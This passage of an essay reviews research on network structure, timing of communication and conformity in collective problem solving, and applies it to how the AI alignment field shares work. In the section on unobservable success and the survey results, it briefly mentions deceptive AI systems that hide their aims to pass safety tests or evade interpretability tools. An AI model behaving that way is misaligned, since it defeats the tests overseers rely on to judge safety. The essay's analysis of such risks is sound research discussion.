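Researchers can also preserve diversity by being careful about what they copy. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Pérez Velilla, Werling, Smaldino and colleagues, 2024) describes a landscape model in which each agent looks at a few others and copies a solution only if most of them share it. Otherwise it keeps searching alone. On complex problems, this rule beat copying whoever was doing best, because several agents had to adopt a solution before it could spread. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) concludes from this research that groups do best when they combine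 a network that spreads information quickly with a copying rule that preserves diversity. People in such a group can see everyone's work without rushing to imitate it.

Pérez Velilla and colleagues point to several studies in which well-connected networks did better when something other than limited communication maintained diversity. A funder who already pays for rival approaches, or a field full of stubborn people, may therefore lose accuracy as well as time by also restricting communication.

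### The price of accuracy

Sharing everything is still risky in some large communities. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) used the 2010 version of Zollman's model, with success rates of 50% and 49%, and varied the size and density of the network separately. After 2,000 rounds, the sparsest networks did best only in communities of up to eight. In communities of twelve or more, very sparse networks also did badly, because the right answer didn't reach everyone in time, and accuracy peaked when about 35% of the possible links existed. With 10,000 rounds, the best density fell to around 20%.

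In communities of 48 researchers, an average of about 80% ended up right whether 4% or 78% of the possible links existed, but the results of individual runs followed different patterns. In the sparse communities, most runs ended with roughly 80% of researchers holding the correct view. In the dense ones, everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. A funder might reasonably prefer the sparse community, because someone in it nearly always has the right answer and others can still learn from them.

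Rosenstock and colleagues' large communities were much safer than this, probably because of the researchers' starting beliefs. In the 2007 model, a community of a hundred almost always includes someone who is nearly certain that B is better and keeps testing it. In Jonard and colleagues' simulations, nobody's starting belief about a method counts for more than eight trials. Each researcher adds one trial per round, so in a fully connected community of 48, everyone sees 48 results after the first round, enough to outweigh their initial differences. A large community therefore doesn't provide protection if all its members are easily persuaded.

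Jonard and colleagues also found a compromise by dividing 96 researchers into tightly connected groups with a few links between them. After 2,000 rounds, groups of 12 to 24 did better than most smaller or larger ones. They did best when about a tenth of the links had been reconnected at random, which joined more of the groups together. The groups could reach different conclusions, and the links between them let mistaken groups discover their errors.

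*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five ways to avoid settling too early: varying the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of people's initial beliefs, the way people learn, and weak ties (occasional links between otherwise separate groups). Jonard and colleagues agree with Wu and O'Connor that reducing connectivity is only one option among several. But Wu and O'Connor favour funded exploration on practical and ethical grounds, whereas Jonard and colleagues stress that greater accuracy often requires a great deal of resources, however a community achieves it. This is also true of assigned exploration, since most protected labs will spend years on ideas that turn out to be worse.

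### What defenders of sparser networks can answer

Rosenstock and colleagues found that fewer links help in only a small part of the range they tested, but this is weak evidence of how often fewer links would help in practice. A simulation can cover easy and hard problems equally, but researchers solve the easy ones quickly and keep working on the hard ones. If the questions that stay open for decades are mostly those with small communities and weak evidence, the narrow range could contain many of the questions that matter. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that they don't know which real communities fall inside it, and claim only that their results should lower confidence in the benefit of fewer links. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) report that researchers studying complex problem solving still reach contradictory conclusions about whether slower or faster networks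 are better.

Assigned exploration also needs someone to decide who works on what. Wu and O'Connor admit that experts often disagree deeply about which theories are promising, and that a central decision-maker would often have no way of knowing how to divide the work. A funder who reads the same papers as everyone else may protect the wrong minority view, and if one funder dominates the field, its mistake affects every lab. In a sparse network, nobody has to make this choice because each group keeps working on what its own evidence supports, including ideas a funder would have rejected.

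This objection is strong against a planner who chooses which approaches to explore, but weaker against random exploration. Nobody has to know which proposal is best to run a lottery, or to require every lab to spend a twentieth of its time on something it doubts. Both methods, though, only work for approaches that someone has already proposed. In a bandit problem the options are given at the start, but in research someone has to think of them.

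## The case for working apart first and pooling later

When people have to come up with the options themselves, seeing each other's work affects which options they think of as well as which they test. Supporters of working apart first therefore care more about when people communicate than about how many links they have. Their evidence comes mainly from landscape search and includes several experiments on people, which the argument over sparse networks has mostly lacked.

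### Getting stuck on a local peak

Imagine a machine with three switches, each off (0) or on (1). Every combination of settings has a score, which people learn only by trying it.

| Setting | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Gita starts at 000, which scores 6. She flips one switch at a time and keeps a change only if the score goes up. All three possible changes lower her score, so she stays on this local peak, although 111 would score 10.

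Hugo starts at 100, which scores 4. If he works alone, flipping the first switch takes him to Gita's setting, which scores 6, and flipping the second takes him to 110, which scores 7. He is equally likely to find either improvement first. From 110, his only remaining improvement is 111, which scores 10. But if he can see Gita's setting from the start, he copies it because 6 is better than 4, and they are both stuck there. If he looks only once he has run out of improvements, half the time he has a 10 for Gita to copy, and otherwise he has lost only time.

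The problem is hard because the switches interact. Turning on the second one lowers the score when the first is off and raises it when the first is on. Researchers usually study such problems with the NK model, in which N is the number of choices in a solution and K is the number of other choices each one depends on. When K is 0, there is only one peak, and anyone can reach it in small steps. The number of local peaks grows as K rises.

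### Efficient and inefficient networks

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 problem solvers on landscapes of this kind. Each could copy a neighbour's solution if it was better, or try a small random change to its own. Lazer and Friedman compared efficient networks, in which news passes between members in few steps, with inefficient ones. The efficient networks had higher average scores early on, but the inefficient ones overtook them. In an efficient network, the first decent solution reaches people in Hugo's position before they have explored their own part of the landscape. It still reaches them in an inefficient network, but later. Because long paths work partly as a delay, supporters of working apart first can claim this result as well as supporters of sparse networks.

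The advantage depends on how hard the problem is. Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, reran the model with 20 choices per solution and every value of K from 0 to 19. They measured how often at least one of the 100 agents found the best solution, since one success is enough in a search for a new drug, for example. In the long run, agents connected in a line beat a fully connected group only on problems of medium difficulty. Both groups succeeded on easy problems. On the hardest problems, the network made little difference because a neighbour's good solution gave hardly any clue to where a better one might be. The pattern was the same when the agents had to find the shortest route through up to 20 cities.

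### Combining separate discoveries

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested whether separation helps people who have to build on earlier discoveries. Derex and Boyd put 144 students into groups of six and asked each student to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. The students mixed three ingredients at a time over 72 trials and earned more money for more effective remedies.

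The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, which opened its own path of better remedies, A or B. Each path had two more ingredients to unlock. After unlocking the third new ingredient on a path, a player could get further only by combining the results of both paths.

In twelve groups, every player saw the other five players' remedies after each trial. In the other twelve, players worked in pairs and, for the first 36 trials, saw only their partner's remedies. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

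The fully connected groups did better at first, but they reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and then stopped improving. Six of them got the third ingredient on path A and four on path B, but none got both. Of the partly connected groups, eleven got the third ingredient on A, eight on B, and seven (58.3%) got both. All seven then combined them. If the arrangement had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes falling among the partly connected groups would have been about 1 in 440.

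In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had taken the same path, so visitors had nothing new to bring. If pairs choose between two paths at random, this should happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve. Isolation leaves the choice of paths to luck, but someone directing the research could have sent at least one pair down each. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths but had contact too early. Some pairs learned from visits that another pair was doing better and switched to its path, and the group never finished the path they had left.

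Derex and Boyd designed the game so that nobody could reach the top by following only one path, and many research problems may not be like this. Players could also copy a discovery without effort. Outside the laboratory, Derex and Boyd expect small isolated groups to lose skills and innovate more slowly, so some intermediate amount of contact is probably best. The partly connected groups had fewer links throughout and also started contact with other pairs late, so the experiment can't show that the delay itself helped.

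### Taking breaks from each other

An experiment with a fixed group of people gives a better test of timing. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. Members saw each other's routes every round in some groups, every third round in others, and never in the rest. Each problem took 17 rounds of 50 seconds, and people could exchange only routes, not arguments (Stafford, *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*).

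At least one of the three people found the shortest route in 44.1% of trials when they had no contact, and in 33.3% when they had constant contact. If the three were equally able and their chances of success were independent, each would have found the route about 18% of the time alone, and at least one of two people would have found it in 32% of trials. By this rough calculation, constant contact lowered the group's success rate almost as much as removing one member would have.

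But isolated people couldn't learn from whoever had done best, so their routes were worse on average than those of groups in constant contact. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as isolated groups did, and their average routes were about as good as those of groups in constant contact. Routes improved most in rounds where people saw each other's work after a period apart.

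Stafford explains that the breaks helped by keeping people's routes different for longer, which gave the person with the best route more to borrow. Even a poor route may contain a good section that the best one lacks. In constant contact, people copied the leader so quickly that their routes soon contained little the leader didn't already have.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save their best route and reload it later had much the same effect as constant contact. Average routes improved, but people explored less. So people can get stuck on their own earlier answers even when they work apart.

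The groups that took breaks also had about a third as much contact as the groups in constant touch, so they differed in the amount of contact as well as its timing. Their large improvements after time apart suggest that timing matters, but don't show how much. A stricter experiment would give every group the same number of contact rounds, with some groups having them early, some late and some at regular intervals. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, networks that gradually become denser can do better than any fixed network, because people explore independently before they pool their findings.

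### What Mason and Watts found

Another experiment on people seems to support the opposite conclusion, but later writers disagree about what it shows. Wu and O'Connor cite it as evidence against sparse links, while Zollman's 2025 survey cites it in support of limiting information. Jonard and colleagues call its findings inconclusive.

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for good places to drill for oil. Players could see where their neighbours had drilled and how much they had earned. People in efficient networks earned more on average, although Mason and Watts had expected inefficient networks to do better because groups can settle on a solution too early in this kind of problem. Groups that shared information were also more successful on average than people who explored independently.

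But Herrmann and colleagues note that the networks did not differ significantly in how often they found the best spot on the map, although the efficient ones did slightly better. Wu and O'Connor's reading is right about average earnings, but the result on finding the best spot is too close to support either side, so nothing in the main comparison favours limiting information.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how many links a community should have, because each player had three neighbours in all eight networks and only the arrangement of the links changed. It didn't test breaks in communication, since information flowed continuously in every network.

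Derex and Boyd think their results differ from Mason and Watts's because the landscapes were different. A player looking for oil could jump to any point on the map, so a group stuck on a mediocre spot could always find a better one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, players had to make a series of discoveries before the second path gave better results, and starting again meant accepting worse remedies in the meantime.

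Later evidence from a more realistic task favours slower, less efficient networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) compared efficient and inefficient networks in each trial of a data science competition. The inefficient networks found significantly better solutions every time.

### How people copy

Differences in how agents copy each other may explain why the same network helps in one study and hurts in another. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated 100 agents on NK landscapes, using ten networks and two copying rules. In its comparison of the networks, each agent looks at three of its neighbours every round. It considers the highest-scoring solution among the three under the "best member" rule, and the most common one under the "conformity" rule. Under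 either rule, the agent switches only if that solution beats its own, and otherwise tries a small change.

On complex problems, inefficient networks outperformed efficient ones when agents followed the best member, but the reverse was true when agents conformed. Barkoczi and Galesic also compared the networks by diameter, the largest number of steps between any two members. Average performance rose with diameter under the best-member rule (correlation 0.83) and fell with it under conformity (−0.77). Conformity produced better final results than following the best member in every network, although following the best member was quicker on simple problems.

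Conformity protects diversity here much as it did in the landscape model that Pérez Velilla and colleagues describe, because agents work alone until some of their neighbours agree. The simulations had 15 yes-or-no choices, and so 32,768 possible solutions. With random starting points, the chance that any two of three neighbours hold the same solution is about 1 in 11,000, so almost everyone begins by working independently. This conformity rule produces a period apart followed by pooling, without anyone having to impose a schedule.

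Lazer and Friedman's agents followed the best member, which fits their finding in favour of inefficient networks. Mason and Watts's players were much more likely to copy a position when two or three of their neighbours held it. This looks more like conformity and fits their finding in favour of efficient networks, though Barkoczi and Galesic admit they don't know exactly what rules the players used. Their explanation also accounts for why people in Mason and Watts's efficient networks explored more than people in the inefficient ones, which is otherwise puzzling.

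The case for keeping people apart is therefore weaker in a field whose members are slow to follow a single success than in one where everyone rushes to imitate the latest good result. Barkoczi and Galesic advise against changing a group's network without first considering how its members learn from each other.

Akçakır and colleagues describe a model in which agents either copy a neighbour or collaborate, using their different perspectives to find solutions neither could reach alone. In this model, sparse networks work better when agents mostly copy, and dense ones when they mostly collaborate. In one set of simulations, groups collaborated for some of ten rounds and copied for the rest. As long as they collaborated for at least the first round, a fully connected group beat a line of agents on both its best and its average result. On this account, people can discuss a problem from the beginning,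 provided they wait before adopting each other's answers.

### Sharing rules that respond to what people know

The schedules in these experiments are all fixed in advance. Pairs meet after trial 36, or groups compare routes every third round, regardless of what they have found. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (August 2026), Colas, Perez and colleagues looked for rules that take account of what each group member already knows.

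The simulations use a version of Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Water and fire make steam, for example, which can be used in further combinations. Ten agents start with four elements out of a possible 720. Their joint score after 150 steps is the number of different elements that at least one of them has made. At every step, a sharing rule, written as a short computer program, selects which past combinations to share with which agents, based on what all ten know. A language model wrote the rules and repeatedly revised the ones that scored well.

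Colas and colleagues ran this search five times and compared the best rule from each run with five standard arrangements, including no sharing, a random network, and the pairs with occasional visits used in the remedy experiment. The new rules beat the best standard arrangement by 33% on average, and the top rule beat it by 37%. They still led by 12% to 49% when the researchers changed the game or the agents.

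Under some of the rules, only rare elements were shared, with the cutoff for "rare" ranging from fewer than 20% to fewer than 40% of the agents having them. Under one, agents were told about failed combinations that they had the ingredients to repeat, so that they wouldn't waste a turn. Under two, agents shared mostly within small groups at first and more between groups later, which resembles working apart and then pooling.

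But a further test counts against the idea that timing matters most. Colas and colleagues replayed the sharing schedules of the most successful rules, with the same senders, recipients, times and number of messages, but chose the contents at random. The average score fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing, so in this game the network and timing gave little or no benefit without the right messages. This doesn't overturn the experiments on people, because a schedule designed around particular messages may well be useless for others. Unlike human learners, the agents also could use a received element only on their next turn, unless they then made it themselves.

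The most successful rules tended to pass on recent discoveries that recipients could use immediately. They were also associated with slightly less varied knowledge early in the game and slightly more varied knowledge later. Colas and colleagues interpret this as isolation followed by sharing, but one would expect isolation to make early knowledge more varied. Both correlations are weak (−0.10 and 0.12), so the interpretation matters little.

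Colas and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on people. Applying them to a research community would be difficult, because the program needs a record of what everyone knows at every step. Researchers would have to report their failures and half-finished ideas to whoever ran it. Even so, the results suggest that a funder could try a simpler version by sending people only the findings they lack and can use.

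### Separate teams checking one result

Scientists already check important results by having teams work in isolation and then compare their findings. The best-known case is the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. The network of radio telescopes had recorded only part of the information needed for a complete picture, so many different images could fit the data. Astronomers also expected to see a ring, and might have favoured images that showed one. In 2018 the collaboration therefore split its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for about seven weeks without discussing their results. Two teams used a long-established type of method and two used a newer one. When the teams compared images, all four showed a ring of similar size that was brighter on one side.

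The agreement was informative because no team could adjust its image to match the others. If all four had worked together, one persuasive person or one early picture could have produced the same agreement. But working apart did not protect against faults in the telescope data, which every team shared.

Many-labs projects in psychology deal with that problem by collecting separate data. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers ran the same 13 experiments on 36 separate groups of participants, and ten of the effects appeared consistently. One unusual group of participants therefore can't mislead everyone, but a flaw in an experiment's design still can, because all the laboratories follow the same instructions.

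Both methods test whether a single result survives a change of analyst or participants. Neither preserves rival theories. The telescope teams all had the same question and worked towards an answer the whole collaboration could accept. If one team had found no ring, the natural response would have been to look for the cause of the disagreement, not to give that team ten years to develop a theory of black holes without rings. The separation could be short because the teams already had the data they needed.

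Each rival theory needs people to work out what it predicts and gather evidence that its opponents wouldn't have looked for. This takes much longer than reanalysing a dataset, and it works only if the groups pursue different ideas. The pairs in the remedy experiment benefited from meeting because some had discovered things that others had not, while the telescope teams' comparison was reassuring because they had all found the same thing.

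Rival theories also make it harder to decide when to end the separation. Derex and Boyd could choose trial 36 because they had designed the game and knew how long it would last, but a research community has to guess.

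## Whether alignment resembles the problems in which isolation helps

The three views on communication differ first on what kind of problem alignment is. In Zollman's simulations, fewer links between researchers helped because the researchers faced a particular kind of choice, and the benefit often disappeared when other modellers changed that choice. Alignment resembles that kind of choice only in some ways.

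| Assumption | How alignment compares | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of options | People still have to invent approaches, and can combine them | Working apart first and pooling later |
| Clear success and failure | Tests stand in for outcomes nobody has seen, and researchers want different outcomes | Open sharing, with people assigned to improve the tests |
| Everyone reads evidence the same way | Researchers disagree more about causes and forecasts than about facts | Open sharing of arguments, after people have judged privately |
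| A hard choice between near-equals | Experts can't separate the leading approaches, though their real value may differ greatly | Sparser communication, if they really are close |
| A small group | The field has hundreds of members, but some agendas have very few | Open sharing across the field |
| Time to wait | Several 2026 forecasts leave only a few years | Open sharing, or short separations |

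### Options that people have to invent

Alignment researchers have no complete list of options, unlike the players in a bandit problem. Arb Research maps technical safety agendas from public papers and posts. It tries to include early ideas but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. They also generally did not think that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test models for dangerous properties, and interpretability, which studies how models work inside. They were least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that the favourites are a local peak, popular because they bring quick,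 measurable progress. Their company works on neglected approaches, so they have some stake in this interpretation.

Approaches to alignment can also be combined, whereas a gambler pulls one arm at a time. Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering would together prevent almost all the failures they consider, if the two techniques are compatible. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Representation engineering reads and adjusts a model's internal states. In this respect, alignment looks more like the remedy experiment, where groups got furthest by combining two separate paths, than like a choice between two treatments.

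The value of an approach also changes over time. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger told McLean that theory was the best work available when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that empirical work now looks much better. Old results stay valid in Zollman's model because a method's success rate never changes, but in alignment someone needs to return to abandoned approaches when AI systems change. A funder can assign someone to do this, but in a sparse network it will happen only by chance.

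### Success that nobody can observe

Every trial in a bandit problem succeeds or fails, and everybody can tell which. Alignment researchers mostly measure what Jha and colleagues call "alignment proxies", which stand in for the outcome the researchers care about. Judging success is hardest for those who fear an AI takeover, because a system that hides its aims would behave well when tested.

If a safe system passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes it 95% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Doubling those odds takes 17 passes. If both kinds of system pass equally often, passes provide no evidence of safety, however many there are. Cutting links between researchers can protect some of them from an unlucky result, but it can't make the test more informative. The field would gain more from assigning people to find out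 what its tests miss.

Researchers also want different results, as the three meanings of alignment showed. Jha and colleagues trace this partly to whether people worry more about incompetent systems, such as a crime-prediction system that learns biased associations from its data, or about very competent systems with the wrong aim. Sharing all the data can't settle this kind of disagreement.

Jha and colleagues suggest separate reviewers and conferences for the different ideals of alignment. This would protect an agenda from reviewers who hold a different ideal, but it would also deepen existing divisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI safety and AI ethics as research silos that share terminology but differ in motivation and scope.

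### How divided the field is

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk by type. In debates on existential risk, about 37% of the points on which the two sides disagreed were causal models (claims about what leads to what), and another 25% were forecasts. Only 19% were factual, although facts made up 39% of the premises overall. If alignment researchers disagree in the same way, sharing more data will settle only a small part of their dispute.

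Experts also differ in their basic picture of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. On a five-point scale, academics rated the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly at 2.93 on average, while safety researchers rated it at 1.29. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, so the survey is better evidence about AI experts in general than about alignment.

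The least worried people in Field's survey were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. More communication might narrow this gap, though people who find the worry implausible may have chosen not to read about it.

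Safety experts disagree too. Among McLean's 17 interviewees, six named interpretability as a top research direction and two spoke against it. Seven accepted some version of the takeover story, and two explicitly rejected it. Newer polls show a similar split. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* put 14 questions to 14 researchers and collected 1,444 votes from a wider community on 15 questions. In the wider community, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will evade interpretability tools, while the researchers were almost evenly split. CaML wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Many of the 14 researchers specialise in animal welfare or in risks of extreme suffering, so they are a poor sample of alignment researchers.

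None of these samples is random, but together they make it hard to argue that the field already agrees about the problem. Researchers may still agree too much about what to work on. Those surveyed by Berg and colleagues predicted very accurately which research directions their peers favoured, but wrongly thought that most peers expected human-level AI within five years. They seem to know which work is popular but not what others believe about the underlying problem.

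### When scientists can answer objections

Zollman's simulated researchers can respond to a bad result only by lowering their credence. A real scientist may look for a flaw in the experiment or a way to repair the theory. The agents in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) do something like this.

Each theory in the model is a branching tree of 85 hypotheses. An agent needs 30 working days to explore one hypothesis fully, and may discover while exploring it that a hypothesis from a rival theory attacks it. The agent then looks for a reply. A hypothesis counts as defended if its own theory contains a reply to every attack on it. Every few rounds, agents count the defended hypotheses they know of in each theory, and switch theories if their own has too few compared with a rival.

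In an invented example, a theory includes the claim that people can judge debates between AI systems, but critics find that persuasive falsehoods often win. The theory's supporters then have no defense of the claim, but they don't have to abandon the theory at once. They can look for a form of debate in which an opponent can expose the falsehoods.

Borg and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting, with 10 to 100 agents divided into teams. Members of a team shared everything they knew every five rounds. The probability that they also shared recent findings with other teams was set at 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Agents who received information had to stop their own research to take it in.

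When each team worked on a single theory, teams that always shared with outsiders finished sooner than teams that sometimes did, and picked the best theory about as often. Teams that never shared were the slowest and least successful. When teams included supporters of rival theories, the amount of outside sharing mattered less, as long as there was some, apparently because teams with internal critics can manage with fewer external ones. Full sharing still saved these mixed teams time in communities of 70 or 100.

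The researchers also tested agents who concealed attacks on their own theory. In single-theory teams, these agents were less successful than honest ones. So the benefit of open communication depends on people passing on objections to their own work, which they have reasons not to do.

This is evidence for open sharing in a field that argues as much as alignment does, but the comparison with Zollman isn't exact. He counted a run as a success only if everyone agreed on the better method, while Borg and colleagues required only that no theory have more supporters than the best one. They chose this weaker standard because they think lasting rivalry can be good for science. Their agents also received all the theories in advance and never had to invent one.

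### When people want to agree

Some researchers may avoid an approach because it is unpopular, whatever they think of the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, give the example of Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician. He had seen variolation, an early form of smallpox inoculation, work in Turkey, but he hesitated to perform it in front of other doctors in England.

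They added this motive to the 2010 version of Zollman's model. An agent's expected payoff from method A is

k(a − b) + (expected success rate of A),

where a is the number of neighbours who used A in the last round, b is the number who used B, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. For B, a and b change places. Unlike the copying rule that Barkoczi and Galesic call conformity, this one rewards agents for joining the majority even when the majority's choice looks worse.

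Suppose a researcher expects method A to succeed 50% of the time and method B 60%. Four of her neighbours use A and one uses B. Her payoff is 0.5 + 3k from A and 0.6 − 3k from B, so she chooses B only if k is below about 0.017. If she were in a ring with one neighbour using each method, the social pressures would cancel out and she would choose B at any value of k.

In simulations with ten researchers, where B succeeded 55% of the time, 96% of communities reached the right consensus when nobody cared about conforming. When k was 0.1, only 55% ended up using the better method, slightly above chance. Having more options made the results worse. With five options and k at 0.5, communities chose the best one 19% of the time, about the same as chance, compared with more than 88% without conformity. Alignment has many more than two approaches, so the five-option result is more worrying for the field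 than the two-option result.

The shape of the network mattered much more under pressure to conform. When k was 0.1, the cycle ended up using the better method in 87% of runs, compared with 57% for the wheel, whose central member has the most influence and faces the most pressure. Two tight clusters joined by a single link polarised in 25% to 50% of runs once the pressure was strong enough. Jha and colleagues' separate conferences could produce such a network if researchers cared a lot about the approval of their own group.

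These results seem to favour sparser communication, but Weatherall and O'Connor point out that each link in their model both carries evidence and exerts social pressure. A real community can separate the two, for example by circulating all its results and collecting opinions anonymously, which would remove some of the pressure without withholding evidence from anyone. Conformity also did less harm when the better method had a large advantage, because researchers gave up more by conforming. Alignment researchers may not feel this incentive to resist conformity strongly, since a popular agenda can bring them jobs and grants long before anyone knows whether it works.

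Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is in alignment. Some of McLean's experts complained of deference, but people who defer because they trust someone's judgement differ from Maitland, because they may change their minds when they see better evidence and he already had that evidence.

### Sharing verdicts as well as findings

Hallgren and colleagues also used their combustion model to test whether a change of theory spreads through shared predictions or through shared support for the theories. They gave 24 connected scientists 80 rounds of evidence for phlogiston, then changed the simulated world so that burning substances gained mass, as the oxygen theory predicts. Four scientists saw the new evidence clearly. For the other 20, measurements of gas and mass counted for only a hundredth as much.

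When the scientists shared their support for the theories, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they shared only their predictions under each theory, the twenty did not reach that certainty in the remaining 520 rounds, and they moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than when nobody communicated. The twenty moved towards it fastest when the scientists shared both, and their predictions were also more accurate than when the scientists shared support alone.

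When the scientists shared both, the change spread quickly through the complete network and through a wheel whose centre had seen the new evidence. It spread more slowly between two clusters, and in the ring, support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended.

Two alignment teams could likewise read all of each other's experiments and use them to refine their own pictures of the problem, without either learning that the other had lost confidence in a picture they once shared. Publishing results doesn't solve this unless researchers also say which picture they now favour and how strongly.

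But announced verdicts caused the cascade in the marble game. The twenty scientists benefited because the four who saw clearly were right, and the same messages could have spread a mistake if they had been wrong. So it seems safer for researchers to record their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, then publish them with their reasons. Hallgren and colleagues' model can't show whether continuing to pursue an unpopular theory is worthwhile, because their scientists don't choose experiments and both theories remain available throughout.

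### Near-equal options in a small field

Fewer links helped mainly when the options were close and the group was small. Expert opinion suggests that the leading approaches to AI safety are close. *Expert Survey* (2025) scores research areas by multiplying their average ratings for importance and tractability, with a maximum of 25. The top three scored 20.19, 19.70 and 19.13. The highest score is based on only four ratings of each kind. If one expert had rated that area one point lower for importance, its score would have fallen to 19.13, the same as third place.

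However, experts may be unable to rank approaches that differ enormously in value. One agenda might prevent a disaster while another contributes nothing. A good test would quickly reveal differences that large, and everyone should see the result. For now, though, alignment seems hard mainly because good tests are rare, and weak evidence is one of the conditions in which sparse networks did better. The scarcity of good tests is probably the best argument for limiting communication in alignment, but that argument would weaken as tests improved.

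The field's size is a reason to doubt that alignment resembles these problems. The UK AI Security Institute's fund alone attracted more than 800 applications, while the Zollman effect is clearest in groups of about a dozen or fewer. But a single agenda may have only a handful of researchers, and one discouraging result could end it. And if hundreds of people follow five leaders, the community may be little safer than a group of five.

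### Time to wait

Limiting communication takes time, and recent forecasts differ on how much time there is. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines overall in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later.

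The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed people who work in national security. Their median best guess for when artificial general intelligence would arrive was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and experienced forecasters thought a major AI-driven harm was more likely than not by 2050.

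Halstead's figures allow a rough estimate of how much delay matters. A programme that finishes in January 2030 has a 40% chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives, and one that finishes in January 2035 has a 20% chance. If results were useless after the coder's arrival, the slower programme would have to be twice as likely to succeed to be equally valuable. That assumption is too strict, since alignment research could continue and might even speed up once AI does the coding. But even if late results kept half their value, the slower programme would need to be about 17% more likely to succeed. In Zollman's example with ten researchers, the cycle's success rate of 97% was only 9% higher than the complete network's 89%.

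The delay in the models can also be far longer than five years. If each round of experiments took one month, the 100 researchers in the earlier simulations would need about 165 years to all become nearly certain if they were connected in a cycle, and 20 months in a complete network. Researchers could act long before then, so the real gap would be smaller, but a permanently sparse network makes little sense under any of these forecasts.

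A deadline can also leave a community divided. In *Temporal Network Epistemology*, Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022) ran a version of Zollman's model on a network that changed according to 110 days of real contacts. Some communities had not agreed when time ran out, and groups that had lost touch with each other could settle on different answers. Such a split may be better than everyone being wrong, but it helps only if the people who build the AI system listen to the group that is right.

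Short separations are much easier to fit into the time available. The black hole teams worked apart for seven weeks, and even three years would leave room for many such periods. Separate agendas that need a decade will finish in time only if the longer forecasts are right. A funder who is unsure of the date could support a few of them while most of the field shares its results and concentrates on work it can finish sooner. Another possibility is to postpone the deadline. Ben Cottier, one of McLean's interviewees, favoured this because he expected people to need many attempts before they found a safe approach.

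## Whether forming a view before reading the consensus makes it independent

Forming one's own view takes the least time of the four practices. It can be done in an hour alone with a blank document, so it is feasible even on the shortest AI timelines. Its advocates hope it will make people better researchers and give the field independent judgements, though the first hope is easier to defend.

### What advocates teach

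Newcomers to alignment are often told to write down naive hypotheses before reading the literature, because other people's framing is hard to ignore afterwards. For those already in the field, tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* assumes that everyone defers on many important questions, and that this is normal and necessary. It advises researchers to find out where they defer and gradually investigate those points themselves, especially the background assumptions that determine what they study. Otherwise they may spend years on work based on an assumption they never questioned. But it also warns against asking the easiest sceptical question, such as "alignment to what?", as a way to avoid learning from others.

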